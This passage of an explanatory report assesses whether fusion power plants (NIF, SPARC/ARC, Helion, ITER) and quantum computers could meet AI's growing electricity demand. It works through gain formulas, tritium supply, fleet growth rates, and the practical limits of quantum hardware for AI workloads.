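A tokamak takes the first approach, using magnets to hold the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber at about 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre. The plasma is about 250,000 times thinner than air, so it has to keep its heat for about two seconds. Laser fusion crushes a small pellet until the fuel is more than 100 billion times denser than in a tokamak. The pellet then flies apart in less than a billionth of a second, but much of the fuel can burn first.

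### Gain in the fuel and gain in the plant

Developers usually report the fusion gain, Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. External heating lowers the required n × τ from the self-heating value above to that value divided by (1 + 5/Q). A gain of 1 requires a sixth of the self-heating value, and a gain of 10 requires two-thirds.

A machine with Q above 1 may still use far more electricity than it could generate. Its heating system wastes some of the electricity it draws, and a turbine wastes more than half of the heat. For a tokamak,

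plant-level gain = heating efficiency × (Q + 1) × turbine efficiency

If half the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma, and the turbine converts 40% of the heat, a Q of 1 returns only 40% of the electricity. A Q of 4 returns all of it, and a Q of 10 returns 2.2 times as much. Magnets, refrigerators and pumps use some of the electricity returned.

Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has passed Q = 1. It fires 192 laser beams at a pellet of deuterium and tritium. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, gives its record fusion yield as 8.6 megajoules, on 7 April 2025. The table shows the energy at each stage of that experiment and adds a hypothetical turbine, which NIF doesn't have.

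| Stage | Energy |
|---|---|
| Electricity the laser draws | about 300 MJ |
| Laser light that reaches the target | 2.08 MJ |
| Fusion energy released | 8.6 MJ |
| Electricity a 40% efficient turbine could make from it | 3.4 MJ |

The gain in the fuel was 4.13, but the plant-level gain would have been about 0.01. News reports sometimes confuse the two. Kaufman writes in *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* that a 2021 experiment at NIF returned about 70% of the power needed to charge and fire the laser, but the 70% is relative to the energy in the laser light.

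A better laser would close much of the gap. NIF's laser turns only 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target. With a 10% efficient laser, a plant would break even at a gain of 25, six times the record. At 8.6 megajoules a shot, a one-gigawatt plant would also need about 290 shots a second, while NIF had repeated its first net-gain experiment only 11 times by July 2026, according to Kaufman.

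NIF's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, and its managers are not trying to turn it into a power plant. Its director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy. In *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade* (2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration announced approval of a more powerful laser for work on the weapons stockpile.

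### The leading machines in late 2026

#### SPARC and ARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a 2018 spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC to show that its design works. The design relies on stronger magnets because, for a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field should reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for the much larger international tokamak ITER. At the same pressure ratio, that would give SPARC about 28 times as much power per cubic metre, so it can be small.

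SPARC has not yet made any plasma. In July 2026, CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was roughly 80% built and that construction should finish in early to mid-2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*. OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor* reports that the machine needs 18 main magnets. CFS had tested 13 of them by late August.

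In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own blog, Shankland (2026) argues that SPARC has a lot of room for error in passing Q = 1 because CFS designed it for a Q above 10. The formula above supports this, since SPARC could still reach Q = 1 at the same temperature with only a quarter of its designed n × τ. Operators can also run either a less demanding plasma at the full magnetic field or a hotter, higher-pressure plasma at a weaker field.

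Governments have built more than 150 tokamaks since the 1960s and none has produced net energy, as Kaufman notes. The best, the Joint European Torus in Britain, produced about 0.67 times as much fusion power as the heating power put into its plasma. SPARC will probably exceed a ratio of 1, but it has little time to do so by the end of 2027. CFS plans to start with low-power pulses and gradually increase the power. If assembly finishes in the middle of 2027, a few months of ordinary faults would push the result into 2028. China is building a similar tokamak, BEST, with the same target year.

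CFS's first power plant, ARC, would deliver 400 megawatts from a site in Chesterfield County, Virginia. That is about 40% of the output of a conventional fission reactor, according to IET's *Fusion firms target early 2030s commercial launch*. CFS aimed to start building ARC in 2028 and supply the grid by the early 2030s, according to the *Written Testimony of Dr. Bob Mumgaard* (2025) to Congress.

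In April 2026 CFS applied to connect its ARC plant to PJM's grid. If approval takes the now typical 55 months, it would come in late 2030, which fits the promised date. The construction schedule is tighter, because work on ARC would begin within about a year of SPARC's first important results. That would leave CFS little time to change the design if SPARC behaved unexpectedly. ARC is still in permitting, and the $1 billion CFS raised in July won't pay for all of it.

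#### Helion

Helion, a company near Seattle, runs its fusion machine in short pulses. The machine forms a ring of plasma at each end, fires the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour and squeezes the merged plasma with magnets. The plasma then expands against the magnetic field, which drives an electric current in the surrounding coils without steam or a turbine.

If the coils recover a share η of the energy, and the machine puts in energy E and gains F from fusion, it breaks even when

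η × (E + F) = E, or F ÷ E = 1/η − 1

To break even, fusion would need to add only 5% to the energy put in at 95% recovery, but 18% at 85% recovery. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that Helion claims efficiencies above 95%, but also that Helion estimates from its models that it can turn more than 85% of the plasma's energy into useful electricity. Troy Carter, who directs the Fusion Energy Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers direct recovery a real advantage if Helion can make it work.

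Helion (2026) announced in February that its seventh prototype, Polaris, had reached 150 million °C and produced measurable deuterium–tritium fusion, both firsts for a private company. Outside experts who saw the data confirmed both results, but neither shows how much of the energy Polaris recovered. Helion has published no evidence of net electricity.

Several physicists doubt that Helion can produce any power. John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company, argues that colliding and compressing the plasmas so violently makes them unstable, so they lose their magnetic field before enough fuel can fuse. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough relies on outdated models and that Helion's pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow.

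A second dispute is about temperature. Helion wants the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, so that it has to put in less energy. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues calculate that collisions pass heat to the electrons too quickly for this to help as much as Helion expects. Helion answers that the pulse ends before the temperatures even out. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026), another physicist, Timothée Nicolas, says that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits to being on the pessimistic side.

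Measurements of the energy going into and coming out of each pulse would largely settle these arguments. Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data about its plasma, so outsiders have to argue from models. The company has also dropped its goal of "net electricity" for Polaris and now aims to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

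#### ITER

ITER is a large tokamak in southern France, which China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together. It should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, for several minutes at a time. It will not generate electricity. Its managers' 2024 plan puts the first deuterium–tritium experiments in 2039, so ITER's results will come too late to help design any plant that opens in the early 2030s.

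#### How the dates have moved

| Machine | Earlier promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS) | Running in 2025 | First plasma and Q above 1 in 2027 |
| ARC (CFS) | 400 MW in the early 2030s | Unchanged |
| Polaris (Helion) | Net electricity in 2024 | Electricity from fusion, no date |
| Orion (Helion) | Online by 2028, 50 MW a year later | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |
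| ITER | Deuterium–tritium fusion in 2035 | 2039 |

According to Mentat, an anonymous website, SPARC's original date comes from CFS's 2018 plan. By that account, SPARC has slipped about two years in eight, which is modest for a new kind of machine, and most of the hardware now exists.

Helion's record is worse. Kirtley said in 2014 that the company could have a reactor running in three years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program*. In November, Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reported Helion's latest date, which is for the full output of Orion, its first power plant. Helion is already building Orion in Washington state, although Polaris has not shown that the method produces net electricity.

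### What Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy

Microsoft signed the first contract. Under the terms Helion (2023) announced, the Orion plant would come online by 2028 and aim for at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. Helion must pay penalties if it fails to deliver. However, one of its directors said in summer 2026 that the contract requires the plant only to connect to the grid and "begin operations" by the end of 2028. Neuhauser found it unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity.

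Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts, half of ARC's output. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion*, CFS described the agreement as "anchored in" SPARC achieving net fusion energy. This wording suggests that Google's commitment depends on that result. *The Challenges of Fusion-Based Electricity for AI Datacenters*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that Google's electricity must come from ARC itself, while a middleman could supply Microsoft from other sources.

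The two contracts add up to 250 megawatts. Amazon is building a single data centre in Indiana that will need 2.2 gigawatts, almost nine times as much.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was in advanced talks for a far larger purchase from Helion, the equivalent of 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a major investor in Helion, had recused himself from the talks. Five gigawatts would take 100 plants the size of Orion, and Helion now expects the first one to reach full power only at the end of 2030. Under the terms discussed, OpenAI would initially get 12.5% of Helion's production. If that share still applied when OpenAI received its 5 gigawatts, Helion would need to produce 40 gigawatts in total, the output of 800 Orions.

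### What no one has demonstrated

A power plant has to run for months at a time. NIF's fuel burns for less than a billionth of a second, and Helion's reactions last a fraction of a millisecond. China's EAST tokamak has held a hot plasma for more than 1,000 seconds, but without producing net energy. No machine has yet combined high gain with long operation, or generated more electricity than it used.

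Helion's pulses would put great strain on the switches and capacitors that store and release the energy. If each pulse produced a net 5 megajoules, a 50-megawatt plant would need ten pulses a second, so this equipment would have to survive more than 300 million pulses a year.

Neutrons from deuterium–tritium fusion damage the plant's structure. A one-gigawatt plant needs about 9 × 10^20 fusion reactions a second, and each releases a neutron with several times the energy of a typical fission neutron. These neutrons knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal and create helium inside it, which makes it brittle. Tammy Ma, who leads fusion energy research at Lawrence Livermore, told Communications of the ACM that existing materials might last one year or five, and that a commercial plant can't replace components made from them every couple of years.

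SPARC won't settle this question, because it will run in short pulses and has no blanket. Mumgaard told Congress that no single company could close the gaps in materials and fuel technology, and asked the government to build test facilities. Money can speed up their construction, but testing whether a wall lasts five years will still take about five years of neutron exposure unless engineers find a more intense neutron source.

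### Where the tritium would come from

Tritium barely exists in nature. It is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, so any stock loses around 5.5% a year. At 40% turbine efficiency, a plant that supplies one gigawatt of electricity for a year must release 2.5 gigawatt-years of fusion energy, which takes

(2.5 × 10^9 W × 3.16 × 10^7 s) ÷ 2.8 × 10^-12 J ≈ 2.8 × 10^28 reactions

Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus, so the plant burns about 140 kilograms a year. That plant alone would use up the world's civil stock, usually estimated at 25 to 30 kilograms, in under three months. Nearly all of that stock is a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors such as Canada's.

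Every deuterium–tritium plant must therefore make its own tritium. A neutron that hits a lithium nucleus in the blanket can split it into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so a blanket that lost no neutrons could make just enough tritium to replace what was used. Real blankets lose some neutrons to the structure, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by one.

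The breeding ratio is the amount of tritium made divided by the amount burned. Designers hope for about 1.05 to 1.15, but no one has measured a ratio above 1 in a working fusion machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined a British research programme on tritium breeding only in July 2026 (*CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026).

A new plant also needs a starting stock, to fill its pipes, pumps and purification systems before its own tritium becomes available. Published designs range from about one kilogram to ten or more, depending mainly on how much of the injected fuel burns on each pass and how quickly the plant can recycle the rest. Once running, a plant can set aside

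surplus per year = (breeding ratio − 1) × 140 kg − 5.5% of the tritium it holds

The table shows how long a one-gigawatt plant would need to produce a second plant's starting stock if it ran all year without stopping.

| Starting stock per plant | Breeding ratio 1.02 | Breeding ratio 1.05 | Breeding ratio 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 5 kg | 2 years | 9 months | 4 months |
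| 10 kg | 5 years | 20 months | 9 months |

Early plants will stop often, which would lengthen all these times. The present civil stock of tritium could start two or three plants if each needs ten kilograms, or 25 to 30 if each needs one. Tritium is therefore a severe limit on the first group of plants, but it need not be for a large fleet with good blankets. Developers might get around the limit by making more tritium in fission reactors, or by starting plants on deuterium alone and letting the tritium build up slowly, but both would take extra time.

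Helion hopes to avoid burning tritium by fusing deuterium with helium-3, which produces fewer high-energy neutrons. That reaction needs a temperature of about 200 million °C, and helium-3 is very scarce too. Tritium decays into helium-3, but so slowly that supplying one 50-megawatt plant this way would take more than 50 kilograms of tritium, about twice the civil stock. Helion could also make helium-3 directly by fusing deuterium nuclei with each other, but it would still have to show that it can make enough.

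### How fast a fleet could grow

Even if fusion works and someone solves the tritium problem, the four-month claim requires AI's power to grow 5.7-fold a year from 30 gigawatts. Fusion would have to supply that growth with about 140 new one-gigawatt plants in the first year and 800 in the second, or 350 and then 2,000 plants the size of ARC.

Those plants would have to exist now. By the end of 2032, when ARC might be running, doubling every four months would require 6 million gigawatts, and fusion would not avoid the waste heat. Even if chip sales only kept growing at their recent pace, AI would need about 760 gigawatts of new supply in 2032 alone, compared with the 0.4 gigawatts ARC would provide.

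No energy technology has grown anywhere near 5.7-fold a year for long. The first fission plant to supply a grid opened near Moscow in 1954. The world had about 1 gigawatt of nuclear capacity in 1960, 16 in 1970 and 135 in 1980, so capacity doubled every two and a half years in the 1960s and every three and a quarter years in the 1970s. At its peak, in the mid-1980s, the industry connected about 30 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

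Solar power took longer to start. Bell Labs showed the first practical solar cell in 1954, and the world had installed only about a gigawatt by 2000. Capacity then grew roughly 40-fold in ten years, doubling every 23 months. In 2024 the world's solar output rose by about 470 terawatt-hours, equal to 54 gigawatts running all year.

The next table applies these growth rates to fusion, starting with one 400-megawatt plant at the end of 2032.

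| Growth pattern | Growth per year | Fusion capacity, end of 2035 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission in the 1960s | 1.32× | 0.9 GW | 4 GW |
| Solar in the 2000s | 1.45× | 1.2 GW | 8 GW |
| Doubling every year | 2× | 3.2 GW | 100 GW |
| Rate that the four-month claim requires | 5.7× | 74 GW | 450,000 GW |

If ten such plants opened by the end of 2032 instead of one, every figure would be ten times higher. Growth at solar's pace would then give 76 gigawatts in 2040. That would be a useful addition to the grid, but only about half of what the four-month claim required in 2026. The figure in the last row passes 100 times the world's present electricity output before the end of 2040.

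Construction time makes rapid growth harder still. If a plant takes four years to build and the fleet grows 5.7-fold a year, builders must have more than 1,000 plants under construction for every one in operation. With a two-year build time, the figure is about 31.

#### The case for building fusion machines in factories

Fusion developers argue that fission's history is a poor guide to fusion because large fission reactors are slow, one-off construction projects. *Our Fusion Future* (Mumgaard, 2025) describes CFS's machines as modular and replicable, and the company as designed to make them quickly. *From SPARC to ARC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that CFS eventually wants to deploy "thousands" of plants. Helion imagines many small generators built in factories, as server racks are, and most of its staff of about 600 are technicians rather than scientists.

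The argument is somewhat persuasive. Solar power grew quickly because factories could make millions of identical panels and improve them with each generation. CFS already has a magnet factory, and one of its engineers told Shankland that the 13 magnets tested so far were practically the same. American regulators have also decided to license fusion under their rules for radioactive materials instead of those for fission reactors, which should shorten approval. And AI companies could afford high prices for the first plants' output.

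Sceptics reply that a factory can't mass-produce a machine that no one has yet made to work. Solar cells had generated electricity for decades before their rapid growth began. If a fusion company builds its production lines before it knows how long the reactor walls last, or whether the blanket breeds enough tritium, it may have to rebuild those lines.

The rest of the plant also limits how fast fusion can be built. A tokamak plant needs steam turbines, transformers and a grid connection, and factory-made magnets don't shorten the wait for any of these. Helion's design needs no turbine, but the capacitors for Polaris would fill 150 shipping containers. Supplying 140 gigawatts would take 2,800 50-megawatt machines, and if each needed as many capacitors as Polaris, the capacitors would fill 420,000 containers. Kirtley told Heatmap that he wants Congress to extend tax credits for manufacturing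 and to support American production of the high-voltage switches his machines use.

Ma thinks the pace depends mostly on funding, and spending could rise a great deal. Private fusion companies had raised $10.6 billion in total by September 2025, little more than 1% of what the five largest builders of AI data centres expect to spend in 2026. More money could pay for several designs at once, along with test facilities and factories. Carter thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s, but he says no company can build one alone and the industry has yet to seriously address problems such as breeding tritium. On that timetable, even a very successful factory programme would not supply a noticeable share of AI's electricity before the late 2030s.

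## Judge whether quantum computers can take over the work

Unlike fusion, which would supply more power, quantum computers would have to help by doing AI's work with less energy. Ammanath recommended them in an article for the World Economic Forum as the long-term answer to AI's energy demand. But each operation on a quantum computer is slow and needs a lot of equipment, so it can save energy only on problems that it solves in vastly fewer steps than an ordinary computer. AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers held in ordinary memory, and quantum computers have no known advantage at that.

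### Qubits, measurement and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Physicists describe the combination with two numbers called amplitudes, a for 0 and b for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the combination. Describing n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits, so 42 qubits take about 4.4 trillion.

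A quantum computer can apply a function to all 2^n possible n-bit inputs in a single run, but measuring the result gives the answer for only one random input. An ordinary computer could get the same result by picking an input at random. A quantum computer does better only when the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, an effect called interference. Researchers know how to arrange this for only a few kinds of problem.

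Qubits also make many errors. Quantinuum's Helios machine uses 98 electrically charged atoms as qubits, and an operation on two of them goes wrong about 8 times in 10,000, according to *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026). Useful calculations need millions or billions of operations, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits to locate errors without revealing the stored information, and a program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, works out what went wrong.

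Adding physical qubits helps only if their error rate p is below a certain threshold. The logical error rate then falls in proportion to

(p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

where d, the distance of the code, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without being noticed. A larger distance takes more physical qubits. If p is above the threshold, adding qubits makes the logical error rate worse.

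### Which problems quantum computers speed up

| Problem | Best known quantum speedup | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring large numbers | Roughly exponential | No one finds a fast classical method |
| Simulating molecules and materials | Exponential in some cases | The calculation needs a good starting state |
| Searching N possibilities | Quadratic, about √N steps instead of N | The machine can check each possibility quickly |
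| Solving N linear equations | Exponential | The data load quickly and the user wants only a summary |
| Multiplying a stored matrix by a vector and listing the result | None | |

Peter Shor published a fast quantum method for factoring in 1994. No one has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly too, but *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts decades of failed attempts to make them do so as strong evidence that they can't. When chemists simulate a molecule, each electron state they include can double the number of amplitudes. An ordinary computer may have to track them all, while a quantum computer needs only one more qubit for each added state.

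Grover's algorithm can find one item among a trillion in about 800,000 steps. No quantum computer can do better unless it exploits some pattern in the problem. For linear equations, the number of steps in the 2009 HHL algorithm grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. But the algorithm requires equations with few non-zero coefficients and solutions that don't change wildly when the data change slightly.

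*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report from a US government workshop, concludes that quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than classical ones, so any quantum advantage must come from using fewer operations. This is a serious problem for AI because any computer, quantum or classical, that has to fetch a language model's weights from memory for each token needs at least as many steps as there are weights in use.

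### Why AI's main task suits them badly

#### Loading the weights

A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read a trillion 4-bit weights in about 0.9 milliseconds. A quantum computer that loaded them one bit at a time, at a million logical operations a second, would need 46 days. It would have to load them again for the next pass, because measuring the result destroys the quantum state.

Loading many bits in parallel would be faster. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) imagined a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits that could each take in one bit every 10 microseconds. The machine would load a gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020. It would need 67 minutes to load the trillion weights, still more than four million times as long as the GB200 rack.

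Many proposed quantum algorithms would need a quantum memory, or QRAM, that could look up every entry of a table in superposition with one query. Every memory cell would have to take part in every query, so if each cell needs its own control and error correction, the amount of equipment grows with the size of the table. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, 2026) point out that the ordinary processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the problem themselves.

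A passive QRAM would avoid this by answering queries without energy or control at each cell. *QRAM*, a survey of the designs, concludes that existing proposals are unlikely to produce a version that needs few resources and works at large scale, though it does not prove that one is impossible.

#### Reading the answer

Thirteen qubits have 8,192 amplitudes, enough to represent the output of one layer of a large language model. But measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, so measuring these 13 gives only a single position in the list of amplitudes. Positions whose amplitudes are larger in magnitude come up more often.

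An ordinary chip can write out the whole list directly, but a quantum computer needs about 820,000 runs to measure each position a hundred times on average, which is enough to estimate the size of a typical number to within about 5%. It has to rebuild the state before each run, and it needs further measurements to find out which numbers are negative.

In a neural network, the output of one layer is the input to the next, usually after a non-linear step such as setting negative numbers to zero. Quantum operations are linear until someone measures the qubits. A quantum computer would therefore need complicated workarounds to run a whole network, or would have to read out and reload the numbers after each layer.

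#### Slow arithmetic

Error correction also makes quantum arithmetic slow. The most demanding basic step is usually the Toffoli gate, the reversible version of an AND gate. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected superconducting machine. A similar gate on an ordinary chip takes less than a nanosecond and needs only a few transistors. Counting both time and hardware, the quantum gate uses about ten billion times the resources.

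Hoefler and colleagues applied this to multiplication. Multiplying the significant digits of two 16-bit numbers takes about 200 Toffoli-type steps, or 2 milliseconds at 10 microseconds each. One multiplier needs the equivalent of about 470 logical qubits, mostly to prepare the special states that these steps use up. A machine with 10,000 logical qubits has room for 21 multipliers, which together do 10,500 multiplications a second. The A100 does 195 trillion operations a second, almost 19 billion times as many.

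This comparison favours the quantum computer because it leaves out additions and the movement of data between distant qubits. Matching the speed of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take roughly 2 × 10^18 of these future machines.

#### Training landscapes that flatten out

Some researchers want to avoid loading a trillion weights by replacing the neural network with a quantum circuit whose operations have adjustable settings. They train the circuit by measuring how a small change in each setting affects the error, then adjusting the settings to reduce it.

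In large, randomly chosen circuits, almost any change to a setting barely affects the result. The typical slope of the result with respect to a setting shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/2) for n qubits, a problem known as a barren plateau. Measurement accuracy improves only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting such a slope takes about 2^n runs. For 50 qubits, a single setting would need about 1.1 × 10^15 runs, which would take 36 years at a million runs a second.

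Researchers can avoid barren plateaus by using smaller or more structured circuits, but ordinary computers can often simulate those efficiently. Even without plateaus, the usual method of training a quantum circuit needs separate measurements to find the slope for each setting. In an ordinary neural network, the slopes for all the weights can be calculated together, with a few times the computation needed to produce an answer.

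#### Classical algorithms that caught up

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It treated customers' preferences as a large table that a few underlying tastes could roughly explain. It also required the table to be already stored in a form the quantum computer could load quickly.

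Two years later, Ewin Tang showed that this way of storing data helps an ordinary computer almost as much. It lets the computer pick entries with probability proportional to their squares, as measuring the quantum state would. The computer can then work out which tastes matter from a fairly small sample, without reading the whole table. Tang's method removed the exponential advantage, although the quantum algorithm may still be faster by a smaller factor.

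Others extended the idea to several machine learning problems, but it works only for tables with a few dominant patterns. Quantum methods for other kinds of table, such as large ones with few non-zero entries, may still have an exponential advantage, but they also have to load the data.

Classical methods have also caught up in physics. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a quantum calculation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force methods, but other researchers later reproduced it on ordinary computers by exploiting the problem's structure.

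### How long before a speedup pays

A quantum computer with slow operations can still win if the problem is large enough. Suppose a quantum algorithm evaluates some function M times, taking t_Q each time. An ordinary computer has to evaluate it M^k times, taking t_C each, and can share the work among S processors. For a quadratic speedup, k is 2. The two take equally long when

M × t_Q = M^k × t_C ÷ S

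so the quantum computer starts to win only on problems that keep it busy for at least

t_Q × (S × t_Q ÷ t_C)^(1/(k − 1))

Babbush and colleagues at Google calculated how long two computations would take on a quantum computer and on an ordinary one. The first is roughly the simplest function they could imagine being useful, with 100 Toffoli gates. It takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on the ordinary one. The second is a step of simulated annealing, a common method for finding good solutions to complicated planning problems. With 512 variables, the step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the ordinary one.

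| Speedup | Classical processors | Break-even time, simplest function | Break-even time, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1 million | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1 million | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

It is fair to compare a quantum computer with many ordinary processors, because most problems that it would speed up quadratically are easy to divide among processors. An error-corrected quantum computer would also probably need thousands of ordinary processor cores just for decoding.

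Making quantum hardware ten times faster would shorten the break-even time for a quadratic speedup a hundredfold. With Toffoli gates a hundred times faster, the break-even time against 1,000 processors would fall to 15 minutes for the simplest function and 32 days for annealing. A thousandfold improvement would cut the break-even time for annealing to less than eight hours, but Babbush and colleagues thought this would probably take a major breakthrough.

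Hoefler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating how complicated the function could be if the future quantum computer they assumed had to beat one specialised chip the size of an A100 within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the function could contain only 0.2 of a 16-bit operation, so even a single multiplication would be too much. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 operations and a quartic one 2.8 million.

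Both teams recommend concentrating on speedups greater than quadratic, which few known quantum methods for machine learning offer. Hoefler and colleagues list many current proposals for speeding up AI training among the likely dead ends, along with weather forecasting and database search. They think the best candidates are problems with little data and an exponential speedup, especially in chemistry and materials science.

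### A claimed advantage on large data sets

Zhao and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at Caltech, MIT and Google, make the most ambitious recent claim about machine learning. They proved that an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory than a small quantum computer to analyse certain large data sets in the same way. The tasks include sorting items into two classes and finding the main pattern in a large table.

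Their method needs no QRAM. Data arrive one random sample at a time, and the quantum computer makes a tiny adjustment to its state for each sample before discarding it. The adjustments add up to almost the same operation as a query to a quantum memory holding all the data. The number of samples this takes is roughly proportional to

data size × (number of queries)² ÷ allowed error

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace ten thousand to a million times as many stored numbers. The tests were simulations, and the team calculated the performance from theory because the full circuits are hard to simulate on an ordinary computer.

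The proof does not depend on any unproven assumption about how hard problems are for ordinary computers, but it applies only to ordinary computers with less memory than the size of the data. In theory, an ordinary computer with room for the whole data set needs about as much time as a quantum computer. Zhao and colleagues accept that the ordinary computer may be faster in practice because its operations are quicker. The data also have to meet conditions similar to those for HHL.

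AI companies don't have this shortage of memory. Even 20 trillion tokens of training text would take only about 80 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. The sampling method would also be slow for a language model's weights. For the 4 trillion bits in the earlier example, with ten queries and an allowed error of 1%, it needs about 4 × 10^16 samples, which would take almost 1,300 years at a million samples a second.

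The result could be more useful for scientific instruments such as particle colliders and telescopes, which can produce more data than anyone can store. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the data keep changing, an ordinary computer with too little memory also needs far more samples. None of this would replace much of the work AI chips do now.

### The machines in late 2026

Quantum computers are hard to compare because companies describe them in different ways. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of random calculation on machines from Google, IBM and Quantinuum, making it larger until the results became too unreliable. Some of the researchers work for Quantinuum, whose machines did best on size.

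| Machine | Qubits | Largest successful calculation | Speed, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | 105 superconducting | 216 operations | 20 million |
| IBM's Boston | 156 superconducting | 204 operations | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 98 trapped ions | 1,504 operations | 303 |
| Helios, with error correction | 4 logical qubits | 40 operations | 4.9 |

Superconducting qubits are fast, but each connects only to its neighbours. Helios can move its atoms to connect any pair, which makes it more accurate but much slower. Error correction made Helios worse on this test, because the simple code that Proctor and colleagues used added more errors than it removed. They did not try to optimise its performance.

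At 4.9 operations a second, loading the trillion weights one bit at a time would take about 26,000 years. Loading might be faster in practice because it needs easier operations than the benchmark, but this machine is still far short of the example's million logical operations a second.

Proctor and colleagues estimate that factoring the 2,048-bit numbers used in encryption would take the equivalent of 250 million of their operations. Calculating the energy of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, would take 340 million. Today's machines fall short by a factor of about 100,000. At the past rate of improvement, they would be able to do these calculations between 2050 and 2070.

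Error correction should allow faster progress. Proctor and colleagues project that a machine with up to 10,000 connected physical qubits and one error per 10,000 two-qubit operations could run about 2 million operations. That is more than a thousand times the present record, but less than a hundredth of the number either problem needs.

#### Progress in error correction

Recent experiments show that larger codes do reduce errors. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a single logical qubit on Helios in codes of three sizes:

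| Code distance | Physical qubits used | Errors per correction cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 in a million |
| 5 | 37 | 38 in a million |
| 7 | 73 | 5 in a million |

The error rate fell about twelvefold with each step. The lowest figure comes from three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. If the twelvefold improvement continued, reaching an error rate of about two in a trillion would take roughly 540 physical qubits for each logical one. Storing information is easier than calculating with it. In the same study, operations on two logical qubits, each stored in a distance-5 code, failed about 70 times in a million.

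More compact codes need fewer physical qubits. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) put two logical qubits in one block on Helios and measured an error rate of 46 in a million per qubit per correction cycle. Their simulations suggest that better physical qubits could reduce the logical error rate to between one in a million and one in 100 million.

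Quantinuum has also begun to run complete algorithms on error-corrected qubits. With the bank JPMorganChase, it ran HHL and an optimisation algorithm that used up to 12 logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The researchers said they had not shown the whole computation to be fault-tolerant, which would mean that no single fault could spoil the result.

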